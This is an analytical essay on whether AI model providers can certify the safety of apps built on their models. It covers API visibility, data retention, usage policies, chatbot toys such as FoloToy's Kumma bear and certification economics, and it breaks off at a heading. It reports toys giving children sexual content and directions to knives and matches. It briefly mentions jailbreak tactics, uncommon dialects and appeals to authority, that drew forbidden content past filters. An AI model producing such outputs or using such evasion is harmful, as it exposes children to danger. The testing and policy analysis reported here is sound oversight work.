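# Can AI model providers certify the safety of apps built on their models?

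## What a model provider can see, forbid and check in someone else's app

A model provider is a company that trains a general-purpose AI model and sells others access to it. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers pay for this access and build products on the models, such as tutoring apps, legal research tools, customer-service agents and talking toys. People who use these products may never learn whose model is inside.

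An app built on a provider's model needs the provider's continuing permission to work, unless the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files and run it. That makes the provider an obvious candidate to certify the app, which means examining it and vouching to others that it meets a standard. Rating agencies do this for bonds, and app stores do something close to it for phone software. Whether a model provider could do it for AI products depends first on how much it can observe of someone else's app.

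### From the user to the model and back

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the supply chain. A provider obtains computing power and data and trains a model. Developers access that model through a hosting company or through the provider's own API, the interface their software uses to send requests and receive answers. Users usually come last, and get access through the developer's app or a store that lists it. The number of developers can grow quickly. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models went from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year.

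Suppose a 12-year-old asks a tutoring app how to lose weight quickly. The app may run the message through its own filter. It then adds the developer's standing instructions to the model ("you are a friendly tutor"), the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps some textbook pages, and sends all of this to the provider with a key that identifies the developer's account. The provider can check both the request and the model's answer with classifiers, which are small automatic systems that score text for signs of misuse. The answer then goes back to the developer's software, which can cut, rewrite or withhold it before the child sees it.

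The provider knows which account sent a request and how many requests that account sends. It also has the model's answer and the full contents of the request, including the standing instructions, which often reveal what the app is for.

The provider usually does not know that the user is twelve unless the child or the standing instructions mention it. It does not see the app's screen, or the advertisement that called the app safe for children. It also can't see the developer's filters on inputs and outputs, so it can't tell whether a bad answer reached anyone. It does not know what other models the product uses, either. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026), from the software company Vercel, describes a gateway that can pass a request to a different provider's model when the first choice fails. In a product built that way, each provider sees only the part of the conversation it served.

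Williams and colleagues point out that developers also have only partial knowledge of how the underlying model was made. Developers may weaken its safeguards without noticing, since even further training on harmless, commonly used data can do that. Providers, in turn, are unlikely to foresee every change that developers make. Williams and colleagues cover only developers who modify a model, which they define broadly to include changes to the software around it. But knowledge is split in much the same way when developers use a model unmodified, because the provider still sees text and the developer still controls the product.

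Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says that developers control their product's design, user base and content flows, and are therefore best placed to handle their deployment's risks. This is a fair description of who knows what, but an odd starting point for a provider that wants to certify apps, because a certifier is valuable only for knowing something about the product that the buyer does not.

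### What retention rules and intermediaries take out of view

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results. Some customers handle health records or bank data and will not accept this. OpenAI offers them two contract options that keep their content out of the logs, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention. OpenAI must approve each customer for these options, and the customer is then responsible for making its own users follow OpenAI's policies. Under every contract, OpenAI still scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for human review.

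Classifiers still run under zero retention, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledged that the existing checks for such customers judge each interaction on its own, while some serious risks show up only across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) included an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question is ordinary on its own, but together they may be the start of an attack.

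Anthropic had already decided that it needed to retain data. From June 2026 it required at least 30 days' retention on its strongest models, for all customers. In a risk report quoted by Axios, it said the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Customers objected. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and that Anthropic held discussions with more than 100 enterprise customers, many of whom found retention hard to reconcile with their own obligations.

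OpenAI's answer, Private Safety Processing, lets automated systems search for patterns across related requests while the content stays either in storage the customer controls or with OpenAI, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the system raises an alert, the customer gets the details and OpenAI gets only a category and a severity. Anthropic followed in September with a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's page on its strongest models, 30-day retention was still the default in November. Eligible customers could for a limited time use zero retention, chiefly for their own internal business applications, but classifiers still ran on all traffic.

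Both designs might catch a patient hacker, but they are less useful for judging an app. OpenAI's staff can learn from an alert's category and severity that something happened in a tutoring app, but they cannot read the app's replies to the child unless the developer chooses to share the conversation. The dispute also shows that the company doing the checking is under commercial pressure. Within three months of introducing a rule it had called essential, Anthropic loosened it, after a rival had offered customers an alternative.

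Intermediaries, the services that pass other people's requests on to a model, also limit what a provider can see. A provider that deals with a cloud platform or a gateway may see one large customer where there are thousands of apps. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), by the Stanford and Harvard researcher Klyman, examines how this affects enforcement. Cloud platforms have their own rules, which differ from those of the companies whose models they carry. Amazon's cloud service, for example, distributed models from seven companies, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60 percent of the restrictions that Klyman counted. Amazon would have had to enforce several quite different sets of rules, and Klyman found little evidence that platforms were doing so. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, now require services that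 give third parties direct access to its models to get its prior approval.

### Forbidding, gatekeeping and certifying

A model provider needs only a contract to forbid something in another company's product. It can also act as a gatekeeper, because it can block the product by cutting off access to the model. To certify the product, the provider would also have to state a standard, examine the product against it, and give a public assurance that other people rely on when they buy, insure or permit the product.

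A company can control which apps it admits without certifying them, and OpenAI explicitly says it does this with third-party apps offered inside ChatGPT. OpenAI has far more control over these apps than over products elsewhere. Its *Service terms* (2026) reserve the right to review, refuse or remove them, but disclaim any obligation to do so. The terms also state that third-party apps "are not developed or verified by OpenAI" and that people use them at their own risk.

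Public assurance is missing from the API business because users may not know whose model an app runs on. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires developers to tell users of a consumer chatbot that they are talking to an AI, but does not require them to say that the AI is Claude, Anthropic's model. A parent who does not know which company's model a toy uses cannot rely on that company's judgment of the toy.

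A working API key mostly means that nothing in an app's traffic has triggered a sanction so far. That is weak evidence of safety if the app has few users, or if its harms do not look like misuse in the text. A provider's decision not to cut off an app could count as silent approval if the provider routinely examined products before or after launch, but providers do not do this.

### The tools, from contract to suspension

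The provider's first tool is the usage policy, the contract terms that limit what customers may do with a model. OpenAI forbids developers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in twelve areas, including medicine, credit, housing, employment and the safety components of products. It also bars them from offering tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, and from implying that the AI itself holds a credential. For minors, the policy lists outcomes to prevent: exposure to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content, promotion of unhealthy dieting, body-shaming, dangerous challenges, and sexual or violent roleplay. It does not prescribe particular age checks or filters. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the wording on minors and high-stakes uses as a clarification of protections and requirements.

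Anthropic goes into more detail about method. Its current policy, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, lists eleven high-risk areas, including legal and medical advice, insurance, hiring and public benefits. In each area, a qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it as a decision. The person affected must be told that AI played a part. In August 2025 Anthropic limited these requirements to outputs that reach consumers, but they now apply to anyone who uses its models for such a recommendation. The policy exempts general information and some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim.

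The same policy covers machines that act on a model's output without human approval. If the equipment could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or temperature. Household devices are exempt if they operate within the manufacturer's built-in limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. A talking toy's hardware could well be exempt, which would leave the rules on minors to govern what the toy says.

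Anthropic says that organisations whose products let children talk to its models should add their own safeguards, and suggests age verification, content filtering, monitoring and guidance for young users. These organisations must disclose that the child is talking to an AI and comply with child-privacy law. Anthropic allows this use even though it restricts its own consumer services to adults.

Google's approach broadly resembled the other two when Klyman recorded it in April 2024. Its standalone Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy restricted legal and financial advice and barred tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It did not ban political campaigning, which OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibited at the time.

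Many of these rules depend on facts that never pass through the API. A rule may require a lawyer to read a draft before the client does, but any such review happens after the provider has returned the answer. Advice on fasting may be acceptable for an adult but breach policy for the 12-year-old in the tutoring app, and the two requests can look identical. The provider can write such rules and punish breaches it learns about, but it cannot verify compliance from its logs.

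Sign-up checks concern the customer more than the product. Anthropic, for instance, forbids stolen payment methods, access from unsupported regions, and returning under another account after a ban. Customers who want looser restrictions face closer scrutiny. Anthropic runs verification programmes for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Providers use these checks to decide whether to trust a customer with a more permissive model, and a company could pass them with a product that is bad for its users.

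Product review is the tool closest to certification, but it hardly exists for ordinary apps. OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications in November 2022, and its new approval rule for intermediaries explicitly excludes apps that merely use a model to power their features. Anthropic comes closer to certification for products used by minors, which it promises to audit periodically. If an organisation has a high rate of violations and lacks the recommended safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to add them, and may suspend it if it refuses or the rate stays high. This process has two elements of certification, an examination and a loose standard. Anthropic's guidelines mention age verification, for example, but set no limit on how often it may fail. They also don't provide for publishing audit results, so a school can't use the audits to choose between two tutoring apps.

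Providers do most of their daily oversight through monitoring. Classifiers can score every request at little cost, and some block an answer immediately. Anthropic cautions that a block does not by itself show a violation, which is sensible, since a nurse may ask the same question as someone planning a poisoning. Determined users can also get around the filters. Klyman cites experiments in which requests in uncommon dialects, or with appeals to authority, drew forbidden content from models despite the filters. But for an app's ordinary users, evasion matters less than harms the classifiers aren't trained to detect. A classifier trained to find policy violations will miss a tutoring app that teaches wrong chemistry in polite language.

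Per-user identifiers make monitoring more precise. With each request, the developer sends a code that stands for one end user, usually a scrambled version of an internal ID. According to Vercel, this helps the developer because a provider that flags one person for abuse can act against that code without affecting the rest of the app's traffic. The code contains no name or age, so a provider can use it to link one person's requests but not to identify that person. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* makes sending the code optional for developers, along with most of the other measures on the page, such as requiring users to open an account or setting up human review of flagged prompts.

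When something goes wrong, the provider can warn the developer, slow its traffic, or suspend or close its account. OpenAI suspended a maker of AI toys in 2025. The threat is serious for a business that depends on one model, but weaker if the developer can switch to another provider's model or an open-weight one. Suspension also does nothing about a product already on sale once the developer has moved it to another model, which could happen within a week.

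### What outsiders can learn about enforcement

Klyman's study is still a useful picture of the rules in early 2024. He collected the policies of 30 companies that train models and recorded 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's 46 and that of the search company Perplexity 12. All 30 companies banned unlawful content, and 26 explicitly banned disinformation or misinformation. Only 8 restricted medical advice, so a developer who wanted to build a symptom checker could find a provider whose policy did not mention it. Klyman notes, however, that a longer list is not necessarily stricter, because a general ban on illegal uses can cover many things.

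Klyman found very little to study on enforcement, because the companies rarely disclosed what they did. His earlier post under the same title reported results from the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores companies on what they publish. Of ten leading companies, three disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, and two gave users any justification when they enforced them. He also sees the policies partly as a way to shift responsibility from the provider to the customer. That criticism has some merit, since many of the current rules begin by telling developers that they are responsible for safeguards. But he also argues that companies tend to be legally cautious and will often obey a clear rule even if nobody enforces it. If that is right, usage policies may do a fair amount of good among established firms but have little effect on careless ones,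 which a certifier would most need to find.

Anthropic now publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it has banned. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and a later update reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, along with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans, or about 3 for every 100 appeals. For January to June 2026, Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

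The eightfold jump in bans does not show that Anthropic watches apps eight times as closely. Anthropic gives only a total, which counts a developer whose product serves a million people the same as a throwaway consumer account. Its description of that total tied bans to its usage policy through the first half of 2025, then added its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. Banning bots that sign up in bulk, or users in unsupported countries, could produce millions of bans without affecting a single unsafe product. The low rate of successful appeals is also hard to interpret, because most people who lose an account never appeal, and Anthropic itself decides the appeals it receives.

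It would help someone deciding whether to trust an app to know how many developers' products the provider examined, what it tested them for, how many failed, and what happened to those afterwards. Anthropic's totals include none of this information, and it can't be worked out from the number of bans.

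## AI toys, 2025–2026: one suspension and what followed

In 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a Singapore company that sells a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma. Most toys of this kind send the child's words over the internet to an AI company's language model and play back the answer.

The case began with a test by the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation. Its annual survey of the toy market included AI chatbots for the first time in 2025, and Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) warned in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that such toys could have disturbing conversations. Landymore reported for the technology site Futurism, in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*, that PIRG tested three toys for children aged 3 to 12 and that one of them, Kumma, had by far the weakest safeguards.

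FoloToy let owners choose which company's model its teddy bear, Kumma, used. With the default, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Kumma gave tips on kissing and, after persistent but simple prompting, detailed explanations of sexual fetishes. With a model from the French company Mistral, it gave directions for finding knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light the matches. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* mentions this difference only near the end, but it matters a good deal here because OpenAI had no control over the Mistral conversations.

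PIRG's testers were adults trying to make the bear fail. According to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025), they conceded that children are unlikely to say "kink" to a teddy bear or to ask follow-up questions as an adult would. They were surprised that Kumma went on at length and kept introducing new explicit ideas. The test therefore shows what the bear could produce, but gives little evidence of how often a child would hear it.

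On 14 November, a day after the report came out, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but now it halted sales of all its products and promised a safety audit of the whole range.

OpenAI runs classifiers on API traffic, and Kumma's GPT-4o conversations had passed through its systems. But OpenAI imposed the suspension after PIRG, an outside group, published its test of the bear. Perhaps the classifiers missed such conversations, or raised alerts that led to no action, or few people besides PIRG's testers had ever talked to the bear that way.

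OpenAI probably lost little by suspending FoloToy. Suspending a larger toymaker would be a harder decision, and OpenAI had announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, that summer. Landymore wondered whether OpenAI would cut off Mattel for the same failure. In a March 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators asked why OpenAI had agreed to work with Mattel, given its own advice that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13.

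### Which model was in the bear?

FoloToy resumed sales before the end of November, after what it called a full week of review, testing and reinforcement. It said it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules through its cloud system. The menu for choosing Kumma's model now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. OpenAI had restored access, according to the headline of Landymore's article, but neither company had confirmed this when he asked, and he could not determine which model the bear used by default.

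OpenAI later contradicted the headline, telling PIRG in early 2026 that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore considers several explanations in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. FoloToy may have been making a false claim, or it may have opened a new account under another name. It may also have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, in which case the GPT-5.1 label was wrong. Access through an intermediary is another possibility.

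To narrow this down, a tester could say an unusual sentence to the bear at a recorded time, and OpenAI could search its traffic for that sentence. A match would identify the account behind the toy. They would learn less from a failed search, because the traffic might run through another company's cloud platform that hosts OpenAI's models, or under a contract that keeps content out of the logs. For now, a parent can't tell whether OpenAI's one public sanction against a toymaker kept its models out of the toy.

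*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica article from December 2025, reports that PIRG retested the Kumma bear and found it no longer gave lessons on matches or fetishes. FoloToy had changed both the available models and its own safeguards in the same week, under pressure from OpenAI's suspension and worldwide press coverage, so the retest can't show which change caused the improvement. The answers about matches are a small clue, because in the first test they came from Mistral's model, which the suspension did not affect. If the bear could still run on that model, FoloToy's own filters or instructions must account for some of the improvement.

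Other toys had similar problems. In January 2026 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, published an assessment of three talking toys called Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Its testers used accounts set to ages 6 to 13. The assessment, *AI Toys* (2026), rates the overall risk as "Unacceptable" and reports that 27 percent of the toys' outputs were inappropriate, including mentions of self-harm, drugs and risky behaviour. That percentage depends heavily on what the testers asked, so it shouldn't be read as the share of bad answers in ordinary play. But the toys were designed for children, and their makers had presumably tried to prevent such outputs.

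### Fifteen minutes to a teddy-bear chatbot

A March 2026 report by PIRG's R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich helps show how hard it would have been for FoloToy to come back under another name, if it did. They applied for developer access at five companies and recorded what each one asked them.

| Provider | Questions at sign-up | Mock teddy bear built | Minimum age for the provider's own chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
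| OpenAI | Basic details only | Yes | 13 |
| Google | Basic details only | Yes | 13 |
| Anthropic | Intended use, and whether the product was for minors | Yes | 18 |
| Meta | Basic details only | No | 13 |
| xAI | Basic details only | No | 13 |

The basic details were things like an email address and a credit card number. PIRG described this as asking "no substantive vetting questions". The testers built a chatbot that imitated a toy bear on three platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

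Anthropic's question about minors did not stop the bear from being built, but it could still be useful later. A provider that knows which customers make children's products can audit them, as Anthropic promises to do. A false answer also gives the provider a good reason to close the customer's account. Cross told Futurism that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who said they were building for kids.

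However, Anthropic's list would have had a gap. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC News story, says NBC's reporters found that Anthropic never showed developers who signed up as "individuals" its extra conditions for products used by minors. A one-person toy business could have missed them in good faith.

PIRG was more puzzled that the companies set different rules for people who chat with their models and people who build on them. Anthropic's spokesperson told NBC that the company limits its own chatbot to adults because younger users face a higher risk of bad outcomes, yet its developers may serve children. OpenAI also allowed toymakers to use its models and held them responsible for keeping minors safe. xAI's consumer terms barred children under 13, but its business terms did not. Google had the strictest written policy,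 which prohibited developers from using its models in any service directed at under-18s or likely to attract them, but PIRG's testers still built their bear on its platform.

Cross argued that it makes no sense for companies without a child-safe chatbot of their own to let anyone with a credit card build one from the same technology. In the companies' defence, a toymaker can restrict a general model to a few stories and songs, filter its output and involve a parent, and the result may well be suitable for younger children than the open chatbot is. But this defence holds only if the toymaker adds those safeguards, and none of the five sign-up procedures included a check for them.

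PIRG also found more than 20 toys advertised online as using OpenAI's models and five advertised as using Google's, apparently in breach of Google's terms. A few were advertised as making some use of Anthropic's or xAI's. These claims are weak evidence, because some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products and some named both OpenAI and Google for the same toy. Still, a provider could spend an afternoon searching online for toys advertised as using its models, then ask each seller which account it used. Fairplay (2026), an American group that campaigns against marketing to children, had complained in a January letter to toy companies that they disclose too little about their models, testing and safeguards. The providers could solve part of that problem by publishing which toymakers they supply.

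OpenAI told PIRG that minors "deserve strong protections", that its rules apply to every developer on its API, that it runs classifiers, and that it acts against developers when it finds violations. This reply covered what happens after developers have access to the API but did not address PIRG's complaint, which was about how they get it.

### Alilo's bunny and the second round of tests

Alilo makes a plastic bunny for children as young as three, with a chatbot subscription at $4.99 a month. PIRG tested it in late 2025 and got sexually explicit answers, much as it had from Kumma. Alilo advertised the bunny as running on an OpenAI model, but OpenAI told Ars Technica (*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*) that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API activity from the company's domain, and was investigating whether Alilo's traffic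 reached its API. Either the advertising was wrong or the bunny's requests were arriving through somebody else's account, in which case OpenAI had no Alilo account to suspend.

Alilo told NBC in December 2025 that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". PIRG tested the bunny again in its next annual survey, in November 2026, which covered seven chatbot toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the bunny again produced explicit sexual advice, and directions to batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags. PIRG concluded that any fixes Alilo had made were insufficient.

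A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs also failed, giving a ten-point list of places to look for knives and instructions for lighting a match. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversation went on. A quick check before launch would miss this known weakness, since the first few answers may be fine. Two more toys had privacy faults. Curio's Grok rocket and Ropet's robotic pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet toy also photographed a researcher even in the mode that its maker says prevents new photos, a fault no model provider could have found by reading text.

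Kumma, the worst toy of 2025, was one of the better ones in 2026. It cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats.

FoloToy lost access to OpenAI's models and repaired its bear, Kumma, while Alilo had no known suspension and its bunny still failed a year later. Both companies had been through a public failure, so bad publicity alone was evidently not enough for Alilo. This is some evidence that a provider's sanction helps, but I would not rely on it heavily because the companies differed in too many other ways. Kumma had drawn far more attention, and FoloToy changed its models, while nobody outside Alilo knows what Alilo changed. If FoloToy's access was still revoked, as OpenAI's account indicates, Kumma's improvement may be due to another company's model or to FoloToy's filters, and OpenAI's part was to frighten FoloToy into doing better.

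### Retailers take over as gatekeepers

In November 2026 NBC News tested a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, whose maker advertised "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" for children aged three and up. *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the cat gave graphic descriptions of massacres and sexual violence. Some of the other toys NBC tested switched from English to Mandarin without warning, and others could not reliably spell "apple".

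After NBC contacted the shops that sold the cat, Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores. Amazon, where NBC had bought the cat it tested, did not respond and was still offering it on 17 November. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reported on 20 November that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the products that PIRG flagged.

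Taking down individual listings did not work very well. The British group Alliance 4 Children tested a plush bunny that connected to ChatGPT and found that it suggested a child could consent to sexual touching. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), summarising the Guardian, reports that Amazon removed the listing, but the toy was back under a different seller 48 hours later, and Amazon removed it again. FoloToy could have returned to OpenAI in the same way, by opening a new account. Both Amazon and OpenAI need to identify the product and its maker, because an account is too easy to replace.

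On 23 November, more than 155 groups and experts, with Fairplay among the organisers, asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. They had counted more than 50 such toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. Many listings promoted the toy for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it required sellers to comply with the law, and eBay said it continually evaluated its policies.

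Nine days later Amazon went much further and started removing toys from brands it had not approved. A brand that wants to sell AI toys there must now get Amazon's approval first and satisfy extra rules on safety and privacy. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists eight brands whose toys Fairplay found were no longer on sale, including Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo. AI companions for adults remained on sale. *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon's delisting covered only the United States and Canada.

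Hale (2026), in *Amazon Requires Approval for AI Toys, but Kid-Labeled Ones Still Showed Up*, searched Amazon's store the day after the announcement and still found AI toys labeled for children. Rachel Franz of Fairplay also said a few had "slipped through the cracks". She added that it was still unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future, and asked the company to make the process transparent.

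Amazon's scheme is therefore gatekeeping with some elements of certification. Amazon says that brands must meet a standard, and shoppers may reasonably take a listing as a sign that the brand has met it. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares the new screening to what Amazon might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. But laboratories can test a fire extinguisher against published standards, and nobody agrees yet on what a talking toy must do to pass. Cross said there is "no consensus yet about how — or if" AI should be in children's lives.

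Unlike a model provider, a shop can see the box, the advertised age, the photographs and the customer reviews, and it can buy the toy and talk to it. But it can't see what happens after the sale. FoloToy replaced Kumma's models in about a week without touching the bear, and another brand could do the same the day after Amazon approved it. A provider can at least see the traffic change or stop. For a networked toy, a single inspection before listing would go out of date very quickly, unless the maker had to report each change of model and have the toy retested.

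### eBay's ban and California's pause

On 4 December eBay adopted a simpler rule. Sellers worldwide may no longer offer toys made for or marketed to children if the toys link to a companion chatbot, according to a spokesperson Faisal quotes. In *Breaking News*, Verghese (2026) welcomed the decision on behalf of Fairplay. Banning the whole category spares eBay the work of judging which toys are safe, but it also removes the safe ones, so a toymaker who spends money on better safeguards gains nothing on eBay. Sellers who already list toddlers' toys with an age setting of 16 to 18 could also easily argue that the rule doesn't apply to them.

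Legislators had started earlier but moved more slowly. In December 2025, two US senators wrote to toymakers. In the letter, from the Office of Senator Blackburn, they objected that many toys for young children rely on AI systems whose makers say they are not meant for anyone under 13. In January 2026, a California state senator proposed a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for under-18s. ToyNews Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) describes the eventual restrictions as a pause on sales for children under 16, starting on 1 January. ToyNews Online is a small blog, and the exact scope of the pause is less certain than its date. The consumer group Public Citizen has also drafted a model state bill that would ban AI toys altogether, which it explains in *AI is not a Toy*.

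It is hard to say how much the coming law influenced the retailers' decisions to remove the toys. Amazon acted within three weeks of two damaging tests and nine days after a public letter, in the middle of the holiday season and a month before California's pause. Any of these might have been enough. If the law had been the only reason, Amazon could have stopped sales in California alone, and eBay would not have needed a worldwide ban. The tests look like the more important cause, since retailers had sold these toys throughout 2026 despite the bill and began removing them within days of the new findings.

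These removals didn't change how the toys talk or help families who had already bought one. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to warn those customers and offer refunds. A bunny that has already been sold will keep answering until Alilo changes it or whichever company supplies the model cuts it off, which the supplier can do only if it knows the bunny uses its model.

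## What economic theory predicts about a private certifier

Parents who bought a Kumma bear could not judge its conversation in the shop, or at home if the child played with it alone. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of such purchases, points out that even experienced buyers may find it hard to connect a bad outcome with a defect in the product. A certifier has more expertise and can pool the experience of many buyers. But it is usually also a business, and it may make more money by withholding some of what it knows.

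### Why a monopoly certifier can profit from silence

Suppose that apps vary in quality from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that a buyer who knew an app's quality would pay exactly that much for it. Buyers don't know the quality, so they pay the average, 1/2. A developer whose app is worth 0.9 gets the same price as one whose app is worth 0.1, so the developer of the better app would pay to prove its quality.

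Now suppose a single certifier can examine any app perfectly at no cost, charges every developer the same fee, and commits in advance to what it will reveal. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, analysed what such a certifier would choose. In this simple case, it earns the most by charging 1/2 and revealing only that the developer has paid.

To see why, assume that buyers take any app without a certificate to be the worst possible and pay nothing for it. If every developer buys a certificate, certified apps are worth 1/2 on average, so buyers pay 1/2 for each. The certifier charges developers the full 1/2, and they are just willing to pay it because they would get nothing without a certificate either. The certifier collects the entire value of the market, and buyers learn nothing.

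At a flat fee, a certifier would earn much less by reporting honestly than by staying silent, because developers of weak apps won't pay to have the weakness announced. Strausz (2004) works out this case in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*. If the fee is p, only developers with quality above 2p pay it. The most profitable fee is 1/4. At that fee, half the developers pay and the certifier makes 1/8 per app on the market, a quarter of what it makes by staying silent.

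Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, prove that a certifier who can charge according to the grade makes the same maximum profit with full disclosure as it would with a flat fee. In the example, it would charge 0.9 for a certificate of 0.9 and 0.1 for a certificate of 0.1, which again averages 1/2. Regulators have proposed flat fees for credit rating agencies to remove the temptation to inflate grades. In Pollrich and Strausz's model, this would leave profits unchanged and make the market less transparent.

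The result also depends on buyers assuming the worst about uncertified apps. If no app had a certificate, buyers would go on paying 1/2, and a developer would gain nothing by paying 1/2 for a certificate, even one that raised its price to 1. So the same market can also settle into a state where no developer buys a certificate. AI apps today are closer to this state, since few people avoid an app because it has no certificate. *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency* (Guerra, 2001) shows that a monopoly certifier can have reason to reveal more when buyers already have a rough idea of quality. A developer whose app has excellent reviews, for example, gains little from a certificate that groups it with average apps.

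### Why the certifier refuses only the worst

Now suppose some apps do harm, so that quality runs from −0.2 to 1. One app in six is then worth less than nothing to its buyer. If the certifier approved everything, certified apps would be worth 0.4 on average, and it could charge 0.4. If it refuses the harmful sixth, the average rises to 1/2, and five sixths of developers pay a fee of 1/2, or about 0.42 per app on the market. A stricter standard would earn it less. If it required a quality of at least 0.5, it could charge 0.75, but so few developers would qualify that it would make only about 0.31 per app on the market.

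The certifier sets its approval threshold at zero value because it collects the full value of every app it approves, so even a mediocre app adds a little to its total, while a harmful one would reduce it. Lizzeri finds the same pattern in a wider class of markets, where a monopoly certifier reveals only whether quality is above some minimal standard, yet can take a large share of the gains from trade.

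The certification standard in this example depends on what the buyer wants, so it ignores harm to anyone else. A chatbot that writes convincing scam emails may be worth a lot to the person who pays for it. The standard also ignores any risk of harm that the buyer doesn't know about or doesn't take into account. If parents would happily buy a toy that keeps a child talking for hours, the certifier has no commercial reason to refuse to certify it, even if a child psychologist might object.

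Usage policies are much like Lizzeri's minimal standard, since they forbid the worst products and do not grade the rest. They differ in that a developer gets no certificate to show buyers.

However, a pass/fail certificate does not have to set a low standard. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study markets where sellers choose which test to take. They also expect pass/fail tests to dominate, and find that a public planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard. In their model, a monopoly certifier maximises its revenue by setting a higher standard than the sellers would and testing fewer products.

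### What changes when certifiers compete

Suppose a second certifier enters the original market and offers to publish each app's exact quality for a fee of 0.05. A developer with an app worth 0.9 keeps nothing if it stays with the silent certifier and 0.85 if it switches, so it switches, and other good developers do the same. The remaining apps are worth less than 1/2 on average, so buyers pay less for them, and the best of the remaining developers switch too. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full disclosure in this way.

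Dranove and Jin are less optimistic. They read the theory as predicting that imperfect competition among certifiers still leaves buyers without full information, because certifiers profit from selling vague grades to weak sellers. Sellers can also shop around for a lenient certifier, especially if nobody can see which certifiers they have already tried.

Certifier shopping can mislead buyers even when no certifier is lenient. Suppose two certifiers are each right on average, but grade any given app one point too high or one point too low with equal chance. A developer who buys both grades and publishes only the better one will overstate the app's quality by half a point on average, because both grades are too low only one time in four. Dranove and Jin trace this argument to Skreta and Veldkamp's work on credit ratings, where the problem has had serious consequences.

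A strict model provider will struggle to compete with a lenient one if users can't tell who approved an app. The newcomer in the example wins customers because buyers read its reports and pay more for good apps. Most users don't know whose model is inside an app, so a strict provider can't promise developers a better price to make up for the higher risk of rejection.

### Rewarding developers who improve

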